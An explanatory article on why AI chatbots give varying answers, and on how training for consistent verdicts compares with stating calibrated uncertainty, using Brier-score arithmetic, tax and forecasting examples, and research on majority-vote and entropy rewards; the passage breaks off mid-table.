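# Stable answers and calibrated uncertainty in AI advice

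## Why AI advice varies, and what calibration means

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text one fragment at a time. Most of them pick each fragment partly by chance, so a person who asks the same question twice can get two different answers. This rarely matters for a poem or a list of gift ideas, but it is a problem for advice, because the two answers may contradict each other about whether a claim is true.

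Developers can train models to vary less, and their customers have good reasons to want that. But the available evidence doesn't settle some questions, and a model that takes the same side of such a question every time may convey more certainty than the evidence supports. Calibration is the statistical term for how well confidence matches the facts. Stability and calibration are both reasonable to ask of an adviser, and whether they conflict depends a good deal on what the training holds fixed.

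### How a model arrives at an answer

A model reads and writes in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial for managers and students, describes how a model generates text. The model uses all the text so far to compute a raw score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, which usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Software called the decoder then draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

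Temperature is the setting that governs how much chance enters the draw. If z(i) is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), with the sum running over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, "yes" with a score of 2.85 and "no" with a score of 2.00. At a temperature of 1, "yes" has a probability of 0.70. At 0.5 its probability is 0.85, and at 2 it is 0.60. At zero the decoder always picks the token with the highest score, which is "yes". Temperature changes how often the decoder picks "no", but not the gap between the two scores.

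Advice usually runs to more than one token, and the random choice of an early token can affect all the later ones. With a vocabulary of 50,000, Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10^93 possible sequences of only twenty tokens. Most of those differences don't matter to a person seeking advice, who cares about the verdict, meaning the side an answer takes, apart from any confidence stated with it. "Yes, I am 55 percent sure" and "yes, I am 95 percent sure" give the same verdict with different stated credences, 0.55 and 0.95. Stated credence is the degree of confidence an answer expresses, in a number or in words. The answer distribution is the probability of each possible answer when someone samples a model's answer to the same question many times. If 70 of 100 replies say yes and 30 say no, the estimated distribution is 0.7 and 0.3.

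How much temperature affects consistency depends on the model. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2025) tested open models by asking each multiple-choice question ten times, and counted a model as consistent on a question if at least nine of the ten answers were identical. Llama-3-8B, a small model, was consistent on 53 percent of general-knowledge questions at a temperature of 0.3, 25 percent at 0.7 and 11 percent at 1.0. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B was consistent on 98, 96 and 94 percent at the same temperatures.

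### What temperature zero leaves unsettled

The same prompt often returns different text even with the temperature set to zero, which should make the output identical every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, notes that commercial services still vary at this setting. Willison (2025) quotes the post's main explanation on his blog, which is that a server handles requests in batches whose size changes with the load. Computers round off when they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of the result. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this order depends on the batch, and that a difference in the last digits can change which token ranks first when the top two scores are nearly equal. The paper warns that the effect is big enough to invalidate benchmark results that don't account for it.

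The rounding matters little when the model gives one token nearly all the probability. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the same noise in token probabilities and found a negligible effect on probabilities near 0 or 1, but a significant one on those between 0.2 and 0.8.

Engineers can remove the rounding problem, though doing so has drawbacks. Even then, temperature zero would guarantee the same reply only when the question is worded in exactly the same way, because the model computes new scores for each wording. Suppose one version of a question gives "yes" a probability of 0.52 and another version with the same meaning gives it 0.47. At temperature zero, a person who asks the first version will always get "yes" and a person who asks the second will always get "no", and neither can tell from the answer that the two options were almost equally likely.

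Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, measured how often rewording has this sort of effect. They took questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks, generated paraphrases by machine, and threw out any that failed two automatic checks for identical meaning. They ran the rest through 13 models with deterministic decoding, which removes random variation in how a model picks its words. GPT-4.1 was right in some wordings but not others for 30 percent of the paraphrase sets from SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions, and 21 percent of those from TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Yet its overall score on SimpleQA was almost the same for the original wording (38.3 percent) as for a majority vote across the paraphrases (38.4 percent), because the questions it lost and the questions it gained cancelled out.

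Answers were graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so some of the mixed sets in these figures contain a wrong answer and a refusal, which is a milder fault than two opposite verdicts. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Within one family of models, Faghih and colleagues found that larger models and those that reasoned at length before answering were more stable, though considerable instability remained in both.

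### The demand for one considered opinion

People expect an adviser to answer the same question the same way, and randomly drawn answers don't meet that standard. A client who hears "you can deduct that" on Monday and "you can't" on Tuesday, with nothing new in the file, will conclude that at least one answer was careless. Pinhanez and colleagues give the example of an AI radiologist that produces contradictory readings of the same X-ray, and they point out that in many countries a company that answers identical customers differently may be liable for deception or discrimination. Inconsistent answers also let a client keep asking until the convenient one turns up.

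Human advisers do not always meet this standard. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) contrasts the models it tested with human advisers, citing research in which the same adviser often recommends materially different products to identical clients. Clients still believe they are paying for what the standard describes, a single opinion that somebody has thought through. The adviser does not have to be confident in that opinion, and the professions have ways of stating how confident an adviser is.

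The most widely quoted figures on how far the models fall short come from Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025), in *Unstable Intelligence*. They extracted 719 hypotheses from articles in marketing and management journals and asked ChatGPT ten times, with an identical prompt, whether each one was true or false. Accuracy rose from 76.5 percent with GPT-3.5 in 2024 to 80 percent with GPT-5 mini in 2025. In *AI gets a D*, Washington State University's press release on the study, Cicek mentions several hypotheses that ChatGPT judged true five times and false five times.

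The release also reports that ChatGPT judged only 73 percent of the hypotheses correctly all ten times. On about half of the other 27 percent (13.9 percent of all hypotheses), GPT-5 mini was wrong all ten times. It was therefore inconsistent much less often than the headline suggests, changing its verdict at least once on the remaining 13 percent, or roughly 95 hypotheses, compared with 20 percent for GPT-3.5.

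The steady errors are arguably the more worrying result. When GPT-5 mini gave ten identical verdicts, it was wrong about one time in six. It leaned heavily towards "true", and recognised only 16.4 percent of the hypotheses that the original research had failed to support. (Published findings are themselves fallible, as Cicek and colleagues acknowledge, so a few of these errors may be no such thing.)

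A study by Chatterjee, Cude and Nicolini in the June 2026 issue of the *Journal of Financial Planning* compared financial advice from seven free chatbots. Their recommended emergency savings for a household ranged from $19,500 to $37,500, according to Quartz (2026). Accounts of the study differ on retirement withdrawals. *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* (Peat, 2026), the University of Georgia's write-up, reports that all seven chatbots recommended 4 percent a year to everyone, while Quartz reports that two suggested 5 percent for some demographic profiles. In either case, the study is mainly evidence that products disagree with each other. It cannot show how often a single chatbot contradicts itself, because measuring that requires running the same prompt repeatedly.

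*Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* tested newer models with repeated runs. In May 2026, GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each chose a conservative, balanced or aggressive portfolio for 1,000 invented investors, five times per investor. Gemini made the same choice all five times for 91.5 percent of investors, GPT for 89.2 percent and Claude for 83.0 percent. No model recommended both a conservative and an aggressive portfolio for the same investor. All three models agreed on only 72.9 percent of investors, mostly because Claude tended to recommend a balanced portfolio where the others recommended a conservative one. The prompts stated every relevant fact, including the investor's risk tolerance, so vaguer questions from real people could well produce more variation.

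Another run of Gemini at temperature zero matched its most frequent choice on 97 percent of the profiles, so the setting mostly returned the majority answer and hid the minority one. GPT and Claude could not be checked this way because their providers don't offer a temperature setting for these models.

### Putting numbers on confidence

A person who asks a question once sees only one reply, not the range of answers the AI might have given or how likely each was. The reply can therefore convey doubt only by stating a credence. Several measures assess the quality of these stated credences, and they detect different faults.

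Calibration is the match between an AI's confidence and how often it is right. If it is well calibrated, about 60 of every 100 claims it makes with 60 percent confidence are true. If only 70 of 100 claims it makes with 90 percent confidence are true, it is overconfident. Nobody can establish either from a single answer, because a claim made with 60 percent confidence can be false even if that confidence was well judged.

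Discrimination is how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. An adviser who gives 99 percent confidence to every right answer and 98 percent to every wrong one discriminates perfectly, but is badly overconfident if half the answers are wrong.

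How much a model's answers to the same question vary can give some indication of whether they are correct. In trials by Pinhanez and colleagues, Llama-3-8B at a temperature of 1.0 averaged 43 percent correct, but 94 percent on the few questions where its answers stayed consistent.

Expected calibration error measures miscalibration. The analyst groups answers by stated confidence, finds the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of answers that were right, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. For example, if 60 of 100 answers have a stated confidence of 90 percent and 45 of them (75 percent) are right, that group's gap is 15 percentage points. If the other 40 have a stated confidence of 60 percent and 24 are right, their gap is zero. The expected calibration error is then 0.6 × 0.15, or 0.09.

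The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared distance between the stated probability and what happened, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Lower is better. A statement of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the claim is true and 0.49 if it is false. Suppose a claim of a certain kind is true with probability p and the adviser states q. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

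The adviser cannot control the first term on the right. The second is smallest when q equals p, so the adviser does best by reporting the probability it believes. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

Four imaginary advisers show how the measures come apart. Each answers the same 100 questions and gets 70 right.

| Adviser's stated confidence | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
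|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on every answer | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 100% on 50 answers (45 right), 80% on 50 (25 right) | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| 90% on 50 answers (45 right), 50% on 50 (25 right) | 0 | 0.74 | 0.17 |

An adviser who is right 70 percent of the time and gives every answer 70 percent confidence has no calibration error, but those confidence levels don't help anyone decide which answers to trust. A low calibration error therefore proves little on its own and is worth reading alongside discrimination or the Brier score.

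All four advisers could be perfectly consistent, giving the same answer to every client who asks the same question, however much confidence they express. Suppose a model's answers to a tax question currently split 70 to 30 between yes and no, and that 70 percent is also the right degree of confidence (it need not be, as the steady errors of GPT-5 mini show). Training could make the model answer "yes, deduct it" every time, or "probably yes, about 70 percent" every time. Either would end the contradiction between Monday and Tuesday. Should developers make the verdict stable, or the statement of doubt?

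## Why a stable answer can be a hedged one

Suppose three tax advisers know that, on the evidence, an expense is 60 percent likely to be deductible. The wavering adviser gives 60 percent of clients an unhedged "yes" and 40 percent an unhedged "no". The confident adviser gives every client an unhedged "yes". The hedging adviser tells every client "yes, with about 60 percent confidence". This is a stable hedge, meaning an answer that states the same intermediate credence each time.

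A point of tax law can have a probability attached to it even though the deduction is either valid or it isn't. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that this can seem odd for questions with one right answer, but notes that a predictor with limited information can still be uncertain. The 0.6 describes the evidence. Of 100 questions with evidence like this, about 60 would turn out "yes", and better evidence would move the figure. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) makes the point more formally, saying that doubt is irreducible only relative to the information the forecaster can observe.

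### The price of each answer

The Brier score can rank the three advisers if an unhedged "yes" counts as a credence of 1 and an unhedged "no" as 0. The advisers are invented, and their scores follow by algebra. The expected penalty for a fixed credence q is, again, p(1 − p) + (q − p)². If q varies from one reply to the next around a mean of m, the average of (q − p)² is (m − p)² plus the variance of q. That gives

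expected penalty = p(1 − p) + (m − p)² + Var(q).

This assumes that the variation is unrelated to the outcome, which is safe here because repeating the question doesn't change the tax code. The first term is still the part the adviser cannot control, which *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) identifies as the variance of the outcome. The second is squared bias, and the third is the variance of the stated credence.

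| Adviser | p(1 − p) | Squared bias | Variance | Brier penalty | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wavering: "yes" to 60%, "no" to 40% | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Confident: always "yes" | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Hedging: always "yes, about 60%" | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 1 |

The agreement rate is the chance that two independent replies give the same verdict. For the wavering adviser, it is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A developer who measured only agreement could not tell the confident adviser from the hedging one.

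A client who asks once is better off with the confident adviser than with the wavering one, because the confident adviser is right 60 percent of the time instead of 52. But the penalty falls by only 0.08. Always giving the same verdict removes 0.24 of variance but adds 0.16 of squared bias, because the adviser now conveys certainty about something that is 60 percent likely. The hedging adviser also removes the variance, but doesn't add this bias.

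Giving the same verdict every time also helps only if the evidence favors that verdict. Suppose the wavering adviser has misread the file, and the probability of "yes" should be 0.4. The expected penalty is then 0.52 for wavering and 0.60 for always saying "yes". If the adviser misread the file in the same way but always said "yes, about 60 percent", the penalty would be only 0.28. GPT-5 mini's steady errors show that such mistakes do happen.

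Counting a plain "yes" as certainty is harsh, because people often say "yes" when they mean "probably". If clients take an unhedged "yes" to mean 80 percent and an unhedged "no" to mean 20 percent, the penalties become 0.33, 0.28 and 0.24. The order is the same, but the confident adviser now does only slightly worse than the hedging one. The harm from an unhedged verdict therefore depends partly on how clients interpret it.

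The choice of the Brier score matters less. *Uncertainty Estimates of Predictions via a General Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2022) derives a similar split for strictly proper scores in general, with another quantity in place of the variance. Some of these scores, such as the logarithmic score, are much harsher. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for a single error made with complete certainty, so the wavering and confident advisers would both receive an infinite penalty. Damani and colleagues use a milder score, which gives a point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier penalty. On the tax question, the hedging adviser scores 0.36, the confident adviser 0.20 and the wavering adviser 0.04. They prove that the best reply under this score is the most likely answer with its true probability, which is what the hedging adviser gives.

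### Probability matching

Psychologists call the wavering adviser's habit probability matching and have studied it for decades. It means choosing each option as often as it turns out to be right. *Integrating probabilistic models of perception and interactive neural networks*, a tutorial review, describes all three ways of answering with the example of a long-haired person who, given some assumed frequencies, is a woman with probability 0.727. An observer can note that probability, always choose the likelier option (maximising), or choose each option with a frequency that matches its probability.

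Matching gets fewer answers right than maximising. Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022), in *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, give the standard example of two buttons that pay out on 70 and 30 percent of trials. Maximising, or always pressing the better button, wins 70 percent of the time. Matching, or pressing each button as often as it pays out, wins 0.7² + 0.3², or 58 percent. In their experiments, adults choosing between two shapes tended to match or to fall between matching and maximising. With three shapes they tended to maximise, and baboons generally maximised throughout. Lo, Marlowe and Zhang (2021), in *To maximize or randomize?*, found strong evidence of matching even when people bet on a lottery with real payoffs.

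Saldana and colleagues think people match because they are looking for a pattern in the sequence, which would be sensible if there were one. That defence does not apply to a language model whose replies differ because of a random draw.

Participants in these experiments could only press one button or another, so they couldn't answer "the left one, about 70 percent". When a choice is the only possible reply, maximising, which means always choosing the likelier option, beats matching. An adviser who answers in sentences can recommend the likelier option every time and also report its probability, so the experiments don't show that an adviser should leave out the uncertainty.

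### Noise in professional judgement

Work on noise, the unwanted variability in people's judgements, comes closer to the arithmetic of the three advisers. Daniel Kahneman, who wrote a book on noise with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that the mean squared error of a set of judgements equals bias squared plus noise squared. Noise here is a standard deviation, so its square is the variance. The formula has no p(1 − p) term because Kahneman measures error against a true value rather than the outcome of an uncertain event. In one insurance company, executives expected underwriters who priced the same case to differ by about 10 percent, but they differed by around 55 percent.

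Kahneman recommends a noise audit, in which an organisation gives the same case to several employees with interchangeable jobs and measures how much their answers vary. Noise is easy to measure this way because nobody needs to know the right answer, but the confident adviser and the hedging adviser would both get the same perfect result.

Kahneman also says that reducing noise improves accuracy. That is true if the bias stays the same, which is easy to ensure when the answer is a number. If underwriters quote $800 and $1,200 for the same case, the company can tell them all to quote $1,000, which removes the noise without changing the average. "Yes" and "no" have no such midpoint, so an organisation that makes a divided verdict unanimous has to shift the average to one or the other. It can keep the average the same only by letting its advisers state a credence.

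### When the hedge itself varies

A stated credence can also differ between samples. Suppose an adviser tells half the clients "yes, about 80 percent" and the other half "probably not, there's a 40 percent chance you can". The mean is still 0.6, but the variance is 0.04 and the penalty rises from 0.24 to 0.28. A client who asks twice can get contradictory verdicts, as before. Stability is therefore useful in hedged answers too, although the penalty is still well below the confident adviser's 0.40.

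Some variation in credences is useful and some is noise. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) shows the difference with a coin. A researcher flips it twice and asks for the probability of two heads, which is 0.25 for someone who knows nothing else. A forecaster who learns the result of the first flip will say 0 after a tail and 0.5 after a head. A forecaster who learns the result of an unrelated flip and mistakes it for the first will also say 0 half the time and 0.5 half the time. The two sets of forecasts vary equally, but only the first forecaster's variation is related to the outcome. Always saying 0.25 has an expected Brier penalty of 0.1875. Knowing the first flip reduces it to 0.125, and relying on the unrelated flip raises it to 0.25.

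An adviser who gives different credences for the same question is like the forecaster with the unrelated flip, because the random draws contain no information about tax law. But an adviser should be more confident about a question on a salary than about one on an unusual home office, and training that made it equally confident about both would destroy information. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, warn against hedging everything to the same degree, as the adviser with 70 percent confidence in every answer did.

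Human forecasters have gained a good deal from reducing noise. Satopää and colleagues analysed a four-year series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Training, teamwork and the selection of talented forecasters each improved accuracy mainly by reducing noise, even though the training was meant to correct biases. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, the same group (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues) found that simply averaging people's forecasts works almost entirely by reducing noise.

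Averaging can do the same for a model's stated credences. Damani and colleagues had a small model, trained to report its confidence, reassess the same answer several times. Its confidence usually varied little, and averaging the assessments improved the Brier score only modestly. This suggests that a trained model's stated confidence can be fairly steady even without averaging, at least when the answer doesn't change. The model was less coherent across different answers to the same question. On unfamiliar kinds of question, its confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100 percent, as if an adviser had told one client "yes, 70 percent" and the next "no, 60 percent".

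### Near-ties

Verdicts are least stable when the evidence is almost evenly balanced, because a shift in credence from 0.51 to 0.49 is enough to turn "yes" into "no". An adviser who gives unhedged verdicts then goes from complete certainty to complete certainty of the opposite, even though the credence has changed by only two percentage points, which most clients wouldn't notice if the adviser stated it.

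Rewording a question is most likely to change an adviser's verdict when the right credence is close to 0.5. Suppose an adviser makes a fresh estimate of the credence each time a client rewords the question, and the verdict depends on whether that estimate is above 0.5. The estimates follow a normal distribution around the right value with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the right value is 0.51, about 42 percent of the estimates fall below 0.5, and two verdicts agree only 51 percent of the time. At 0.6 they agree 96 percent of the time, and at 0.7 more than 99.9 percent. The variance of the credence is 0.0025 in all three cases, so the adviser's judgement is equally steady even when the verdicts make it look erratic.

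This affects how to interpret the findings of Faghih and colleagues on reworded questions. A changed answer may mean that the model failed to recognise the same question, which is a real fault. It may also mean that the arguments on each side were nearly balanced and the new wording was enough to change the verdict. Measuring agreement between verdicts doesn't distinguish the two cases. Consistency training, which rewards a model for giving matching answers, would then have the most to correct on close questions, where an unhedged verdict is least justified.

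A tiny change in credence can still change a hedged answer, for example if an adviser says "it's a toss-up" below 60 percent and "probably" above it. But the client hears a much smaller change than if the answer had gone from "no" to "yes".

### What a second opinion can recover

The wavering adviser has one advantage over the confident one, because a client who asks repeatedly can estimate how uncertain the answer is. About 60 of a hundred replies would be "yes", with a standard error of roughly 5 percentage points. Ten replies would give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 15 points. The confident adviser says "yes" every time, whether the evidence supports "yes" at 0.51 or at 0.99, so asking again tells the client nothing new.

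Most people ask once, so this doesn't help them much. It is more useful to researchers and to companies that build products on a model, because they can afford to sample it many times. The hedging adviser gives everyone the figure in a single reply, provided the figure reflects its actual uncertainty.

The wavering adviser's split happens to match the evidence, but a real model's may not. The observed split depends partly on the sampling settings, as *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) points out. One common setting, top-p, limits the draw to the most probable tokens, keeping just enough for their probabilities to add up to p. A value near 0 almost guarantees consistent answers, whatever the model's underlying probabilities. The paper suggests a value of 1, which keeps the full distribution.

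Models also struggle to produce a given split on request, as *Failure to Mix* (2025) found when it asked them to output "1" with a specified probability and "0" otherwise. That experiment tested whether models can follow an instruction to randomise, not whether their ordinary disagreements reflect the evidence. Still, the result suggests that telling a model to say "yes" 60 percent of the time is an unreliable way to make its replies reflect doubt.

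### Advice that has to end in a recommendation

Clients want to know what to do, and "about 60 percent" can sound evasive. An adviser often has to recommend something, but the right recommendation depends on how bad each mistake would be as well as on which answer is more likely.

Suppose that claiming the deduction would save the client $1,000 if it is valid, and that a wrong claim would cost $3,000 in penalties and fees. If the deduction is valid with probability p, the expected cost of claiming is $3,000(1 − p) and the expected cost of not claiming is $1,000p, so claiming is better only when p is above 0.75. At 0.6, "Yes, you can deduct that" is more likely to be right than wrong, but a client who acts on it has an expected loss of $1,200, twice the $600 expected loss from not claiming.

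Another client might face the opposite costs, with $1,000 at stake in a wrong claim and $3,000 in a missed one, and should claim at any probability above 0.25. The two clients have the same legal question and the same evidence, but the second should claim and the first should not. An unhedged "yes" or "no" would suit only one of them, while "about 60 percent" suits both because each can compare it with their own threshold.

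The squared bias in the Brier penalty is closely related to these losses. If each client's two losses are scaled to add up to 1, with t for a wrong claim and 1 − t for a missed one, then t is also the client's threshold. A client with a threshold between 0.6 and 1 who takes "yes" as certain will claim when it would be better not to, which adds t − 0.6 to their expected loss. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average extra loss is 0.08, exactly half the confident adviser's squared bias of 0.16. The 60 percent of clients with lower thresholds lose nothing, so an unhedged "yes" harms only the 40 percent for whom a wrong claim is worst relative to a missed one.

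An adviser can make a firm recommendation while stating how uncertain they are about the law. For example, they can say: "Don't claim the deduction. It's probably valid, about 60 percent, but a wrong claim would cost you three times what a right one would save." They can give the same advice to every client with the same costs. If they don't know the costs, they can say that at 60 percent, the client should claim only if a wrong claim would cost less than one and a half times what a right one would save.

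Recommendations have near-ties too, but they lie at the client's threshold instead of at 0.5. With a threshold of 0.75, a shift in credence from 0.76 to 0.74 changes the advice from "claim" to "don't claim". This change matters little, because the two actions have almost the same expected cost there. A firm could reasonably adopt a fixed rule for close cases, such as not claiming when in doubt, and train its advisers to always apply it. As long as the advisers still stated their credence, nobody would mistake the rule for certainty about the law.

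Refusing to answer is also perfectly consistent. Yona and colleagues consider a set of answers in which a model has a well-calibrated confidence of 60 percent. If it declines to give any of them, it withholds the 60 percent that are right along with the 40 percent that are wrong. They would rather it gave the answers with suitable hedges, and they compare it to a doctor, whom patients trust for distinguishing a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis. A hedged answer can also include a firm recommendation, just as a doctor who is unsure of the diagnosis can be definite about which test to do next.

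### Where a plain answer is right

Some questions don't need a hedge. If the evidence gives an answer a 99 percent chance of being right, the expected Brier penalty is 0.0100 for stating it as certain and 0.0099 for stating it with 99 percent confidence. The difference is too small to justify the extra words, and a client who hears a caveat on every settled fact may stop noticing the caveats that matter.

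It is hard to tell which facts are settled. Consistency isn't a reliable guide, because a model can make the same mistake every time. A developer needs other evidence that a model is right before training it to answer without a hedge.

Fixed policies are a clearer case. If a shop accepts returns for 30 days, "30 days" is the right answer because the shop chose that limit, and every customer is entitled to hear it. Kahneman's concern with noise is mainly about organisations that want this kind of consistency. A policy can also settle how a firm acts in doubtful cases, but not whether a doubtful factual claim is true.

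Safety instructions should be plain for a different reason: the threshold for acting is low. Suppose that failing to call an ambulance for a heart attack is 99 times as harmful as calling one unnecessarily. Calling is then better whenever the chance of a heart attack is above 1 percent. At 10 percent, the case for calling is so strong that discussing probabilities would waste time. An AI can give everyone whose symptoms carry that risk the same instruction, "Call an ambulance now", even though the honest answer to "Am I having a heart attack?" is "probably not".

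## How rewards for agreement turn a divided answer into one verdict

Whether consistency training makes a model more certain depends on what the developer requires to match. This can be two sampled answers, two whole answer distributions, or an answer and the model's own account of how reliable it is. Only a reward for matching sampled answers encourages certainty whether or not it is justified.

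### What has to match

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a general formula that covers all these cases. Ordinary training judges a model on one answer at a time. They argue that this misses faults that only a comparison reveals, such as a verdict that shifts to suit whatever opinion the user has just expressed. Their consistency function, φ, depends on two related questions, x₁ and x₂, and on the answers y₁ and y₂ that the model samples. It equals 0 if the answers stand in the required relation to each other and −1 if they don't. Training tries to maximise its average value,

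E[φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)].

The developer chooses which questions count as related and what the relation is.

In the simplest case, x₁ and x₂ are the same question and the two answers must give the same verdict. The average of φ is then the agreement rate minus 1. If the model gives answer i with probability p(i), the agreement rate is

Σ p(i)².

The wavering adviser's 60/40 split scored 0.52. A 70/30 split scores 0.58, a 90/10 split scores 0.82, and only a model that gives the same answer every time scores 1. The score is lowest at an even split and rises as the split becomes more uneven. The formula doesn't take evidence into account, so a model that always says "no" scores 1, as does one that always says "yes".

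A model that gives the same hedged answer every time also gets a reward of 1. The reward penalises doubt only when it appears as variation between answers, which is the only way a model that never hedges can show doubt.

In an appendix, Pres and colleagues say that when users' backgrounds differ but are irrelevant to the question, the model's answer distribution should be roughly the same for both users. For paraphrases, they instead require the two sampled answers to be equivalent. Both requirements could be summarized as "the same question should get the same answer", but a divided model can meet the first while staying divided, whereas it can reliably meet the second only by settling on one answer.

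Suppose a developer compares two wordings of one question. The table shows the chance that replies to the two wordings give the same verdict, and how much the probability of "yes" differs between them.

| Model's behaviour | Chance that sampled verdicts match | Gap between distributions |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" 52% of the time to one wording, 47% to the other | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| "Yes" 60% of the time to both | 0.52 | 0 |
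| Always "yes" to both | 1 | 0 |
| Always "no" to both | 1 | 0 |
| Always "yes, about 60%" to both | 1 | 0 |

A developer who wants to close the gap between distributions has almost nothing left to do in the first row and nothing in the second. Any shared distribution meets that goal, so the model can keep a 60/40 split. A developer who wants sampled verdicts to match is only about halfway there in both rows, and can make real progress only by making the model certain.

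Samples are enough to measure the gap. The developer draws two replies to each wording, adds a point for each of two matches across the wordings, and subtracts a point for each match within a wording. If p and q are the two distributions, the average score is

2Σ p(i)q(i) − Σ p(i)² − Σ q(i)² = −Σ (p(i) − q(i))².

Subtracting the matches within each wording cancels the bonus for certainty, and the score reaches its maximum of zero whenever the distributions are equal.

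Training a model to give the same distribution of answers however a question is worded removes the influence of the wording but not of random sampling. If the model gives one verdict 60 percent of the time and the opposite verdict 40 percent of the time, two clients who ask the same question will still get contradictory verdicts 48 percent of the time. Other kinds of training can still remove the model's uncertainty, because a model that is certain of the same answer under every wording also has matching distributions.

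A developer can also require a model's description of itself to match its behaviour, and Pres and colleagues treat calibration as an example. Before answering a question, the model states the probability q that it will answer correctly. The developer then samples N answers, checks them against the truth and calculates

score(q, (a₁ + … + a_N)/N),

where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the score is a proper scoring rule. Over many questions with 60 percent evidence, the wavering adviser would do best to state 52 percent and the confident adviser 60 percent, because q is the chance of giving the right answer. Neither has to change a single verdict.

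This check needs outside information because, as Pres and colleagues note, the model cannot determine on its own which answers were correct. If a developer compared the model's stated confidence only with how often it gives each answer, a model that always answered "yes" could pass by stating 100% confidence.

Pres and colleagues warn that a model can satisfy a consistency function in useless ways, for instance by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself. To prevent this, they propose combining the consistency reward with ordinary training, or penalising the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. They don't argue for perfect consistency. Enforcing consistency could also make a model harmfully rigid in tasks that need flexibility, and they regard the extent of that problem as an open question.

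Combining a reward for sampled agreement with ordinary training limits the loss of doubt but doesn't prevent it. Suppose 60 percent of the training texts on a question say "yes" and 40 percent say "no". Ordinary training, which maximises the average log-probability of the texts, would reproduce the 60/40 split. If the developer adds the agreement rate to that objective with a weight of 0.5, the split that maximises the total is 68/32. A weight of 1 makes it 79/21, and a weight of 2 makes it 90/10, even though the texts are the same.

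### Rewards for siding with the majority

Most experiments with rewards of this kind come from mathematics, where developers want to keep training models on problems that have no answer key. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several replies to a question, a formula gives each reply a reward, and training makes the replies with higher rewards more likely. Without an answer key, the reward has to come from the model's own output. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) surveys these methods and tests several of them.

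The best-known method is majority voting. The developer samples N replies, extracts the final answer from each, and sets the reward for a reply y at

r(y) = 1 if its answer is the most frequent of the N, and 0 otherwise.

One variant instead sets each reply's reward to the share of sampled replies that have the same meaning. The average reward is then the agreement rate, apart from a small correction because every reply matches itself.

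Majority voting amounts to nearly the same thing. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, calculates how hard it pushes on a question with two possible answers. With three replies per vote and the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the average push on the log-odds of "yes" is

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1),

where p is the probability of "yes". The slope of the agreement rate on the same scale is exactly twice this. A developer who rewards the majority of three is therefore training for agreement, whether or not consistency was the aim.

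Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, dispense with the vote and reward low entropy. Entropy measures how widely a distribution is spread. It is 0.67 for a 60/40 choice, 0.33 for a 90/10 choice and zero for a certainty. For a reply of T tokens, the reward is

r(y) = (1/T) Σ_t Σ_v p_t(v) log p_t(v),

where p_t(v) is the probability of token v at position t. This is the average entropy with its sign reversed, so the highest possible reward goes to a model that is certain of every token.

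The reward used by Prabhudesai and colleagues raised the scores of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, from 11 to 27 percent on 30 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 31 to 37 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Rewarding the model just for putting its answer in the right format led to scores of 16 and 34 percent. They acknowledge that overconfidence could be a problem, and responded by testing accuracy on a wide range of models and datasets. But accuracy can improve while doubt disappears, as the wavering adviser's doubt would if it always said "yes".

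He and colleagues prove where repeated majority voting leads. The training they analyse balances the reward against a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the current model. If an update reached the best possible balance, it would multiply the probability of every majority reply by e^(1/β) and then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The odds of the majority answer would become

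p′/(1 − p′) = e^(1/β) × p/(1 − p).

With β at about 1.44, each update doubles the odds. The table tracks a question that starts at 60/40. Its last column assumes a 60 percent chance that "yes" is true.

| Updates | Probability of "yes" | Agreement rate | Expected share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
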